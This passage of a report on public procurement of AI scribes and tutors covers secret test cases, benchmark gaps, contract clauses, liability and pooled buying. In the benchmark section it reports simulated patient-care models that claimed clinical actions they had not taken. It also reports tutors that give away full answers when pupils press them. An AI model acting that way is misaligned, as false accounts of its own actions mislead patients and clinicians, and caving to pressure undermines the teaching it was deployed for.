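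Draper and colleagues' results for speech impairments were much clearer. The scribe recognised speech affected by a cleft palate almost perfectly but did far worse with phonological impairment, in which a person confuses or leaves out certain sounds. A single average for "speech impairments" would have hidden this difference. The contract can allow for such differences by barring the scribe's use with one group while the hospital uses it for everyone else and pays a lower fee if the excluded group is large.

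Buyers will have to collect most of this evidence themselves. *Beyond Time Saved* reports that most published evaluations of scribes involved English-speaking patients in straightforward appointments. Topaz, interviewed by Medical Economics (2025), advises clinics to compare a varied sample of notes with what people said and to track accuracy by patient group, rather than wait for vendors' figures.

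### Keeping the test cases from the vendor

The eClinicalWorks case showed why a buyer needs test cases that the vendor has not seen. Even an honest vendor's product can score misleadingly well on published tests, because developers train models on large collections of text that may include the questions and answers.

Real mistakes make the best secret test cases. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, based on interviews with users, describes a scribe that recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's own. Another note included remarks from a nurse who had come into the room to discuss someone else's chemotherapy. A hospital could script a consultation in which a husband mentions his own kidney transplant, then check whose history it appears in. It could also include an interpreter who mistranslates a dose, since *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient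 AI Scribes* found that scribes copied interpreters' mistakes into notes. The original error would be the interpreter's, but a scribe that processes both languages might flag the mismatch, and the hospital needs to know whether it does.

A buyer that keeps its test cases secret still has to treat bidders equally. It can publish the types of case, the marking rules and a few examples, then test every bidder's product on the same secret set. A vendor that fails should be able to see enough of its mistakes to challenge the marking. The buyer then has to retire the cases it has revealed.

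When a product runs on the vendor's own computers, as most chatbots do, the vendor receives every test question and could store it. The contract should forbid the vendor from keeping test material or using it for any purpose, and the tester should use ordinary-looking accounts. The buyer can also replace a third of the cases each time it repeats the test. If a new version does much better on the old cases but no better on the new ones, the vendor may have prepared for the test.

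### What public benchmarks leave out

Vendors often cite benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions for comparing AI models. A low score is a good reason to be wary of a model, but a high score is weaker evidence in its favor because the benchmark may differ from the buyer's situation.

A requirement for an AI tutor should specify how long the test conversations will be. *SafeTutors* (Hazra, Ghuku and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models as tutors in maths, physics and chemistry. In one example, a pupil solving 3*x* + 5 = 20 asks whether *x* is 2. A good tutor would tell the pupil to put 2 into the equation and check, while a poor one would correctly answer 5 and show all the working, leaving the pupil nothing to do. On average, the models failed as teachers in 17.7% of single exchanges but in 77.8% of longer conversations. In the longer conversations, simulated pupils pushed the tutor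 harder and harder towards bad teaching, so an ordinary class would probably see fewer failures. Ten of the models were also fairly small. But pupils do keep asking for the answer, and a test that stops after one reply can't show when the tutor gives in.

Health benchmarks have the same limitation. *How Well Do Benchmarks Evaluate LLMs' Use for Personal Health Informatics?* (2026) reviewed benchmarks for chatbots that discuss people's own health data and found that every one with reusable tests covered only a single exchange. Only one included a check of whether its scoring method worked. Some defined safety as broadly as "no risk of emotional, medical, or physical harm", which is hard to score, just as a requirement that a product be "safe and accurate" is hard to enforce.

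Benchmarks also tend to leave out the person using the product. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what they should do. When the researchers typed the full scenarios into three chatbots, the chatbots named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots did so in fewer than 34.5%, worse than a control group that mostly used internet searches or their own knowledge. Users often left out important symptoms and did not always follow good suggestions. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

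Neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted these failures well. In several cases a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. Newer chatbots than the three tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) may be better at asking for missing symptoms, but a buyer can't tell that from an exam score. A health service should watch some patients use a chatbot before offering it more widely.

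More capable models help, but they don't remove every safety gap. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) tested ten models in 12,000 simulated conversations with patients. The weakest models reported clinical actions they hadn't taken and left out crisis helplines in mental health emergencies. The best reliably escalated clear emergencies but still had some safety gaps. AI models also played the patients and judged the conversations, so the results are more useful for ruling out weak products than for approving strong ones.

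The product a school buys may also perform differently from the model in the benchmark. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent identical questions to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the ordinary chat website and through the API, the direct connection that software developers use and that most benchmarks rely on. Accuracy was on average 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. For ChatGPT, the gap was about as large as that between two successive versions of the model. The researchers could not be sure that both routes led to exactly the same model, and a buyer cannot be sure of this either. An AI tutor adds its own instructions and filters to another company's model, so the buyer should test it through the interface that pupils will use.

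Benchmarks for schools have further gaps. According to *EduZone* (2026), most safety tests are designed for a pupil talking to a tutor, and tools for teachers have received little systematic testing. *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (2026) argues that developers have to measure what pupils learn, because benchmarks for good teaching are still being developed.

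### Clauses that ordinary software contracts lack

Ordinary software contracts cover whether a service is running. For AI scribes, NHS England suggests a target such as 99.9% availability, which allows just under nine hours of downtime a year. A scribe could meet that target while producing notes with made-up examination findings every day, so an AI contract also needs terms about the product's output and how the product changes.

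The vendor should give notice before it changes the model, the standing instructions that shape its answers, or its filters. Vendors prefer to promise notice only of "material" changes, but that lets them decide what is material. The notice period has to be long enough for the buyer to repeat its test, and two weeks is too short for a test that takes 50 hours to mark. Urgent security fixes need an exception, with notice the same day and a test afterwards.

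The buyer should also have the right to stay on the old version until the new one passes, or to go back to it if a fault appears later. A small edtech company may be unable to promise this for long, because the developer of the underlying model may withdraw old versions. In that case the buyer should at least be able to switch the product off and stop paying.

**Logs and audits.** NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the NHS in England, advises organisations to record which AI tools and versions they were using at any time. It also recommends recording the thresholds they use to detect "drift", a gradual change in a model's performance, and how clinicians considered the AI's output. Much of this information is held on the vendor's computers, so the contract has to give the buyer access to it. An auditor can usually check the product's inputs and outputs without seeing how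 the model works, which addresses vendors' frequent objection that an audit would expose trade secrets.

The GSA's draft AI clause of June 2026 required vendors to report incidents within 72 hours, according to PubKGroup. That is reasonable for a suspected data breach but too slow for a fault that stops an AI tutor from alerting staff to suicidal pupils. A contract can set a shorter deadline for faults that could injure someone, counted from when the vendor first suspects the fault rather than when it finishes investigating. The vendor should also have to report faults that other customers find in the same version, because a single school may see too few cases to notice a pattern.

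A ban on training with pupils' or patients' data should bind every company that receives the data. The GSA's draft extended duties to model developers and others who had not signed the main contract (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026). Without a similar term, a tutoring company could keep its own promise while the developer of its model trained on pupils' conversations. The contract should also override the vendor's standard terms, as an earlier GSA draft did (Crowell & Moring, *AI for Government*, 2026). Otherwise the vendor might argue that a teacher who clicked "accept" on a new licence had agreed to different terms.

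The buyer needs a right to suspend the product, or just one feature of it, immediately and to pay nothing for that period. This right should be separate from the right to end the contract. The GSA's June draft gave vendors written notice and a chance to fix a problem before the government ended a contract for cause, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). This is fair to vendors, but pupils shouldn't have to keep using a dangerous AI tutor while the vendor tries to fix it.

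The buyer can hold back part of the fee until the product passes its acceptance test, and another part until it passes a check later in the year. As with the German health apps, neither payment should depend on hours of use.

Before signing, the buyer can ask for a sample export of its records to check that they will be usable when the contract ends. The vendor's duty to delete its own copies at that point should cover backups and anything it passed to subcontractors. Deleting a pupil's essays does not remove what a model has already learned from them, so the ban on training has to apply from the first day.

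### Who pays when someone is harmed

If a doctor approves an AI-written note with the wrong dose and a patient is injured, the patient will probably claim against the hospital. In guidance published alongside the National Commission's report in September 2026, NHS Resolution says such claims are "far more likely" to target the NHS organisation than the AI's developer. NHS Resolution's schemes cover clinical care that involves AI, including pilots and staff's use of AI for patient care without approval, but they won't pay to defend someone against criminal charges of gross negligence.

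This protects patients and doctors, but the NHS has to pay unless it can recover the money. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a law firm's summary of a statement by legal experts, describes two ways to recover money from the developer. A hospital trust can use an indemnity, a promise in the contract to reimburse it, or ask a court to make the developer contribute under a 1978 law. NHS Resolution advises trusts to require insurance from the manufacturer and a clear way to recover money. A trust that agrees to carry the risk itself may take on extra liability.

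Patients will often find it hard to sue the developer directly. Britain's product liability law dates from 1987 and covers defective "products", which may not include software on its own. Clyde & Co suggest that it might cover an X-ray machine with AI built in but probably not a chatbot that a doctor consults. A negligence claim could also fail if the doctor reasonably relied on a tool that was wrong, and the patient might get nothing. Medical Protection's *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (2026) calls on the government to classify AI systems as products. The organisation supports doctors who face claims, so it has an interest in moving costs to developers, but developers have more control over whether the software is defective. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, is reviewing the 1987 law.

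Even a good indemnity may be worth little if the contract limits what the vendor has to pay. Vendors commonly try to cap their liability at about a year's fees. Suppose a trust pays £50,000 a year for an AI scribe, and an error that was entirely the vendor's fault leads to a £2 million claim. With that cap, the trust could recover only 2.5% of the cost. A much higher cap for injuries would help, but only if the vendor is insured up to that amount, because a start-up can't pay £2 million from its own funds. The buyer should read the insurance policy as well as the certificate. Browne Jacobson's *AI liability in healthcare* warns that some insurers now exclude AI and that many policies don't mention it.

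Markham suggests making each party liable for what it controls. The vendor should pay if it changes the model without notice and the new version confuses two drugs, while the hospital should pay if it uses a scribe to suggest diagnoses when the vendor has forbidden this. Establishing which of these happened will often depend on the logs, so a buyer that neglects them may lose a valid claim.

A school is in a weaker position than a hospital because NHS Resolution's schemes don't cover it and it may have accepted the vendor's standard terms without a lawyer. It will also struggle to prove a loss. If an AI tutor gives pupils the answers all year and they learn less algebra, nobody can put a figure on the loss, and the school may recover no more than its fees. If a tutor gives a child dangerous advice, the harm may be grave, but it may be hard to prove that the advice caused it. A school should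 therefore concentrate on remedies that don't depend on proving a loss in court, such as suspending the product, withholding payment, getting a refund and ending the contract early. It should also ask its insurer whether its policy covers harm from AI.

### A sample schedule for an AI tutor

The following example schedule, with invented numbers, is for a maths tutor that pupils aged 11 to 16 use in a school district. A lawyer would have to adapt it to local law.

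| Subject | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Missed danger | The tutor alerts the named member of staff within five minutes when a pupil discloses a serious risk of harm. Test: 240 secret conversations for each of three groups (ages 11–13, ages 14–16, and pupils learning English). Pass mark: no more than one missed or late alert in any group |
| False alarms | No more than 5 alerts in 500 harmless conversations |
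| Answers given too soon | The tutor gives a full solution before the pupil has shown any working in no more than 15 of 300 problems, with the pupil asking for the answer five times in each |
| Testing | The district runs the tests on school laptops. Two teachers mark the maths conversations separately, and a third settles disagreements |
| Failure | The district does not accept the tutor. The vendor may try once more within 60 days, with new cases. After a second failure the district may leave and get its money back |
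| Updates | 30 days' notice of any change to the model, instructions or filters. The old version stays in use until the new one passes. If that is impossible, the district may switch the tutor off and stop paying |
| Logs | The vendor records the version, messages and alerts, keeps them for 90 days, and gives the district or its auditor access within five working days |
| Incidents | 24 hours for a fault that could injure a pupil, 72 hours for a suspected data breach |
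| Data | No training on pupils' data by the vendor or any company it uses |
| Suspension | The district may suspend all or part of the tutor immediately and pays nothing for the suspended part |
| Payment | 60% of the annual fee after the first test, 20% after a repeat test in January, and 20% after a repeat test in May |
| Liability | The vendor is liable for up to 20 times the annual fee for injury caused by its breach, with insurance to match and no cap for deliberate misuse of data |
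| Exit | A usable export within 10 days, and written confirmation of deletion within 30 |

With one missed alert in 240 conversations, the upper bound on the tutor's miss rate is just under 2%. Testing against a stricter limit of 1% would take about 475 conversations for each group, or 1,425 in all. The district can automate sending the scripts and timing the alerts, so most of the work is writing realistic conversations with help from staff who know how children disclose abuse or self-harm.

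The pass marks for false alarms and early answers are simpler limits on the rates testers observe. A tutor that gives the answer too soon in 15 of 300 problems, or 5%, passes, although its true rate could be somewhat higher. The district can accept that uncertainty more readily for a fault that wastes a lesson than for one that leaves a child in danger.

A small district might manage only 50 conversations for each group. Even if the tutor missed no alerts, the upper bound on its miss rate would be about 6%. The district should put that figure in the contract and share it with child protection staff, so they know not to rely on the tutor to notice a pupil in trouble.

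## What limits a buyer's power, and does buying together help?

If a small school district drafted a schedule like the one above, a large AI company could refuse to sign it. Even if the company signed, the district might have nobody to run the tests, and its teachers might be using other AI tools that no contract covers. Buyers can overcome some of these problems by working together, but they then depend on each other's checks.

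Two interview studies describe these limits from the buyer's side. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 employees of seven American cities. For *Spending wisely*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, Machirori and Studman (2024) interviewed 29 experts from 19 organisations about AI in English local government and held a workshop with 17 participants. Neither study focused on schools or hospitals, and neither can show how common a problem is. The American researchers found most of their cities through personal contacts, and large cities dominated the sample. The British group included suppliers, regulators and academics as well as council staff.

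### One buyer against a large company

City employees told Johnson and colleagues about vendors that would not say whether they trained models on the city's data, or how accuracy differed between groups of residents. Vendors often said the information was proprietary. Some would not let cities opt out of new AI features in software they already had. One city that was struggling to reach a vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls.

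A buyer can walk away from a purchase if someone has the authority to refuse it. One city required an AI review before any purchase, and an IT director there cancelled one when the vendor told her that basic information about its model's performance was proprietary. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even when vendors had failed to meet the city's standards. A school district can avoid this problem at little cost by giving its reviewer a veto.

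Buyers find it harder to give up a product once their staff depend on it. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but others struggled to disable AI features in software they couldn't do without. According to Machirori and Studman, a few large suppliers also dominate the market for English councils, so suppliers may not believe a council's threat to go elsewhere.

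Free products also weaken the buyer's position. In *Bringing ChatGPT for Teachers to more U.S. school districts* (2026), OpenAI promises American schoolteachers free use of the product until June 2028. A district can't withhold part of a fee it doesn't pay, and the company loses no revenue if the district leaves. By 2028 the district's teachers may have planned two years of lessons with the chatbot, which would make it harder for the district to negotiate a price.

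A district has more power over a small company than over one with a billion users, because losing one customer hurts an edtech start-up that has only 30. Start-ups often add the filters and alerts that protect pupils, so a district can press them to improve these features. But a start-up may have no more influence than the district over the developer of the underlying model.

### AI that arrives without a purchase

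Johnson and colleagues concluded that American cities acquire most of their AI without a formal tender. Employees pay for subscriptions with a city purchasing card, accept donated software or open free accounts. One official said his department had little idea what others bought below a certain price. He recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to the vendor. Whether anyone reviews a product often depends on its price, which is a poor guide to risk in such cases.

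Some cities review AI tools even when they don't go through a tender. One reviews everything from an outside company, including gifts. Three of the seven had set up an AI review separate from tendering, so that it could also cover cheap and free tools. Such reviews still depend on staff reporting what they use. If a teacher pastes a pupil's report into a chatbot on her own phone, no purchasing system will record it. Blocking websites won't stop her either, but she has less reason to do it if the school offers an approved tool that works well.

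Vendors can also add AI to products that schools already have. New York City has tested whether a buyer can control this. In July 2026 its schools chancellor, Kamar Samuels, asked principals to hold off buying software until the city had finished its AI guidance, according to Chalkbeat's *Kamar Samuels asks NYC schools to pause software purchases* (2026). Education Week (2026) reported that in September, when the city suspended most pupils' use of generative AI, it said it would switch off the AI parts of about 38 previously allowed products. It would drop any product whose AI parts it couldn't switch off.

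The results so far are mixed. In October, after more than a month of requests, Chalkbeat obtained New York City's list of 38 AI tools barred in schools and contacted the company behind every product (*NYC barred 38 AI tools in schools*, 2026). A handful had turned off their AI features, and the city had cleared their products for use. So a buyer of New York's size can make vendors change what its own pupils see. But several others said that their products did not use the kind of AI the city had restricted and that they didn't know why they were on the list. The list also included a chatbot that the city's Education Department had developed itself.

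The list may also be incomplete. *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that Samuels acknowledged schools might have other AI tools, partly because companies add features in updates. He said vendors "absolutely must communicate" such changes to the city. A contract clause requiring notice would let the city enforce this. Michael Mulgrew of the teachers' union wanted the city to deal with the problem at the source, so teachers would not have to work out afterwards whether their software was allowed.

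Some features are hard to separate from the rest of a product. In *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* (Klein, 2026), Victor Lee, a Stanford education professor, says that ordinary text prediction now sometimes uses generative AI. Los Angeles told pupils not to interact with the AI summaries in Google's search results, but pupils will still see the summaries. Meg Leta Jones, a Georgetown professor who studies technology and families, thinks districts can at least turn off the most problematic features aimed at pupils. Districts would find this easier to enforce if their contracts banned specific functions, such as writing a pupil's essay, instead of "generative AI", because staff can check for a function by trying the product, without knowing what kind of model is behind it.

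England has not required suppliers to tell schools about new AI features. In April 2026 an MP asked whether the government was making sure that schools and parents knew about and agreed to the AI in products such as Google Workspace. The minister's answer, in Parallel Parliament's *Primary Education* (2026), referred to the product safety standards and data protection guidance. Neither requires suppliers to disclose new features as a condition of sale.

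### Too few people who can judge AI

Many city employees did not know what to ask an AI vendor, and some who did could not interpret the answers. One privacy specialist's department asked vendors for their model's R-squared, a measure of how closely predictions fit the data, but did not know what value was good enough. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of wrong answers with the vendor. A purchasing specialist told Johnson and colleagues that she would not be doing her job if she couldn't protect her city from AI's risks.

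Machirori and Studman heard similar accounts in England. Councils often left suppliers to evaluate their own products, and data protection specialists sometimes joined the discussion after colleagues had chosen what to buy. Guidance did not necessarily help, since the institute's earlier review of 16 official documents had found more than 50 terms for ideas related to social benefit. The Local Government Association's *Responsibly buying AI* also says that council staff need more support to question AI companies and to write contracts that let them track a product's effects.

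Buyers don't need a data scientist for every test. When the vendor of a gunshot detection system gave one city no guidance on evaluating it, city staff developed their own measures. A pharmacist can recognise a wrong dose in an AI scribe's note, and a maths teacher can see when an AI tutor has given away the answer. Buyers are more likely to lack time and someone to design the test and work out how many cases it needs, but one expert could do that design work for a hundred districts.

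Many of the city employees thought vendors should do the monitoring. Vendors have better access to the data but little reason to report bad results, so a buyer that relies on them entirely may hear about a fault only after it has harmed someone. Machirori and Studman recommended a national taskforce, lasting at least three years, to produce contract templates, measures of success and training for councils. Councils already had 16 documents, so ready-made contracts and tests would probably help them more than further principles.

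### The cost of checking

Vendors complain that public buyers keep asking for the same evidence, and techUK wants the NHS to assess each product only once. In June 2026 it pointed out that the National Commission's call for evidence, which drew 761 responses, had found similar concern about duplicated checks. Patients also lose out if paperwork delays a useful product.

Repeated checks are hardest on small companies. If 50 hospital trusts each run a check that takes a vendor 40 hours, the vendor spends 2,000 hours on them, a little more than one person's working year. That is over a tenth of the staff time of a company with ten employees, but only about 0.1% for a company with 1,000. Safety checks can therefore leave buyers with fewer and larger suppliers, which reduces the buyers' bargaining power. Framework agreements can have the same effect. Machirori and Studman heard that central government's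 frameworks priced out smaller vendors because the minimum value of a bid was usually high.

techUK speaks for companies that would save money from fewer checks, and some of the repetition it objects to is useful. If 50 trusts each read the same security certificate, 49 of them are probably wasting their time. If they each test X-ray software on their own patients, they may get 50 different results, as hospitals did with Epic's sepsis model. The NHS could cut the first kind of work without touching the second.

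### Shared questions: the GovAI Coalition

The GovAI Coalition grew out of one city's weak bargaining position. Staff in San José asked AI companies about privacy and data use, and the companies were reluctant to answer. Other governments had the same trouble, and about 50 agencies met in November 2023, according to City of San José's *Government AI Coalition*. Membership had passed 150 by March 2024, when a Carnegie Endowment (2024) article co-written by someone working for San José described the coalition's first templates. The coalition now has more than 700 member agencies, according to a brochure from e.Republic (2026), an events company.

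Members share model AI policies, a form for vendors to describe their products (the FactSheet), and contract clauses. A vendor that accepts the clauses must prepare for and fix AI incidents, and let the agency monitor and audit the system's performance. Most of the cities in Johnson and colleagues' study planned to use only the parts they considered most important. The clauses also don't cover software that an employee buys with a purchasing card, because nobody negotiates a contract for it.

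Vendors have to complete a FactSheet before they can join the coalition or sell to its members. Of the 39 forms that Kuehnert and colleagues examined, 16 earned the top score for explaining the product's purpose and limits, but 21 contained no performance results. In one of the others, the vendor claimed "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", but a buyer can learn little from that figure without the questions the company used.

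Vendors had some understandable reasons for saying so little. Competitors can read the public forms, and a company that builds on another firm's model often doesn't know what data the model was trained on. If only buyers could see the forms, vendors worried about competitors might answer more fully, though public records laws could still force the forms' release.

There is little evidence that the coalition has changed any products. In the closest example, an agency assured a vendor that its answers did not have to be perfect. Kuehnert and colleagues report that the conversation helped the agency and vendor improve the system, but they do not say what changed. They advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone, and suggest that governments tell each other how the products they bought have performed.

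### A privacy agreement that other districts can join

American districts have pooled much more of their work on privacy. Future of Privacy Forum's *The First National Model Student Data Privacy Agreement Launches* explains that federal law and many state laws require particular clauses in contracts covering pupils' data. Thousands of districts were therefore negotiating similar documents. The Student Data Privacy Consortium publishes a standard version, the National Data Privacy Agreement. Members of the consortium's parent organisation include schools, education ministries and software vendors, according to Access 4 Learning Community's *National Data Privacy Agreement v2* (2025). Vendors' involvement probably makes them more willing to sign, but it also gives them a say in how strict the terms are.

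When one district signs a privacy agreement with a vendor, the vendor can offer the same terms to other districts. In May 2026, for example, the education company Wilson Language signed such an agreement with a district in Delta County, Colorado. *Colorado DPA Acadience* (2026) lets another district get the same protection by signing a short form and notifying the company, if the district also has its own contract for the service. The protection ends when the original agreement ends, so a district that joins late should check the end date.

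The Student Data Privacy Consortium has participating districts in 40 states, and counts more than 222,000 standard agreements since 2016. In April 2024 its public registry covered over 12,000 schools and districts and 6,674 suppliers, according to WSIPC's *Version Two of SDPC's National Data Privacy Agreement is Here* (2024). The consortium estimates that the agreements have saved more than $111 million in legal fees. It reached that figure by assuming that each agreement saved the district and the vendor an hour of a lawyer's time at $250:

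222,000 × 2 × $250 = $111 million

The real saving could be much higher, because negotiations can take far longer than an hour. It could also be much lower, because many small districts would have accepted the vendor's terms without hiring a lawyer. For those districts, the gain is better protection of pupils' data.

In August 2026 OpenAI signed offers under this scheme covering ChatGPT for Teachers in 16 states. A small district in Vermont can now get privacy terms from one of the largest AI companies without negotiating, which it could hardly have done alone. This is good evidence that pooling gives buyers more leverage over contracts. It is weaker evidence that pooling gives them leverage over products, because OpenAI describes its policy of not training on teachers' data "by default" as part of the product's design and does not say the agreement changed anything.

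A district should still read the agreement it is joining. EdLaw's *National Data Privacy Agreement (NDPA)* lists three variants, including one that vendors can adapt and one that districts can modify. None of them replaces testing the product. Districts can join the teachers' union's AI standard in a similar way.

### Framework agreements in the NHS

NHS framework agreements pool the purchase itself. A tender notice for NHS Shared Business Services' *Healthcare AI Solutions* (2026) appeared in May 2026. It is an open framework, so new suppliers can apply at intervals during its life, which suits a market where companies appear every few months. NHS organisations and other public bodies will be able to buy from the framework, whose aims include reducing duplication and making standards more consistent. The notice also describes the products as "safe", but a hospital will want to know what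 suppliers had to prove to be listed.

Buyers and suppliers both told Machirori and Studman that procurement frameworks did not make clear whether or how anyone had vetted the products. The listed company may also be a reseller that knows little about how the AI works. The organisations that run NHS frameworks earn commission on the contracts that buyers award through them, so they have a financial reason to list products rather than turn them away. They could address some of these doubts by publishing who tested each product, which version they tested and what they found.

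Frameworks can spread a product quickly. The first framework specifically for AI in health care, in 2022, covered software that helps doctors interpret stroke patients' scans. The government provided central funding, and all 107 stroke centres in England adopted the technology. The funding probably mattered at least as much as the framework. Fast adoption also doesn't show that vendors made their software any safer in order to win a place on the framework.

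### Assessing a product once

techUK's preferred model for the NHS is the Innovator Passport, a scheme intended to let one NHS body reuse another's assessment. American city employees told Johnson and colleagues that they too would like someone independent to vet AI products for them. The Local Government Association wants an official British standard for managing AI to be compulsory across public purchasing. That would give buyers a common baseline, though not a test of any product.

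How much of an assessment another buyer can reuse depends on what the assessor examined. These invented findings show the difference:

| What the first buyer found | Can another buyer rely on it? |
|---|---|
| The vendor encrypts records and limits its own staff's access | Yes, while the certificate is current |
| An AI tutor sends pupils' messages to two other companies | Yes, for the same version and settings |
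| An AI tutor notices when pupils disclose a risk of harm | Mostly, but each school must check that alerts reach its own staff |
| X-ray software finds 90% of cancers | Partly. Each hospital needs a test on its own machines and patients |
| Radiologists still read low-priority X-rays carefully | No. This depends on the hospital's staff and workload |

### When everyone copies a weak check

A mistake in a shared check can also affect all the buyers who rely on it. Clinics across Ontario chose from a list that could include an AI scribe even if it scored no points for accuracy. Poor contract terms can spread in the same way. Johnson and colleagues found that cities joining another government's contract often did not renegotiate it to add terms on AI. Poor terms can also last a long time, because some government AI contracts run for a decade or more, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

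Suppose 20 districts are considering an AI tutor with a dangerous fault. A district that finds the fault doesn't buy the tutor, but it doesn't warn the others.

| Who checks | Chance that each check finds the fault | Average number of districts that buy the tutor | Chance that all 20 buy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each district separately | 40% | 12 | Under 0.01% |
| One good shared check | 90% | 2 | 10% |
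| One weak shared check | 30% | 14 | 70% |

The good shared check protects far more pupils on average, but its failures affect every district that relies on it. The weak shared check is worse than letting each district make its own decision. Even a weak check helps a district that would never have tested the tutor, unless the approval persuades it to buy a product it would otherwise have avoided. A large hospital with its own specialists has more to lose by giving up its own tests.

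Buyers can reduce the risk by combining the two approaches. If three of the 20 districts also tested the tutor themselves and told the rest what they found, the chance that everyone missed the fault would fall from 10% to about 2%. This assumes the checks are independent. If all four checks relied on the same vendor documents, the extra three would add very little.

A shared list needs someone with the power to suspend a product when a member reports a serious fault, and a quick way to warn everyone who has bought it. Members should also be free to add their own requirements. Larger members could take turns running the extra tests, because a district with two IT staff will rarely manage them.
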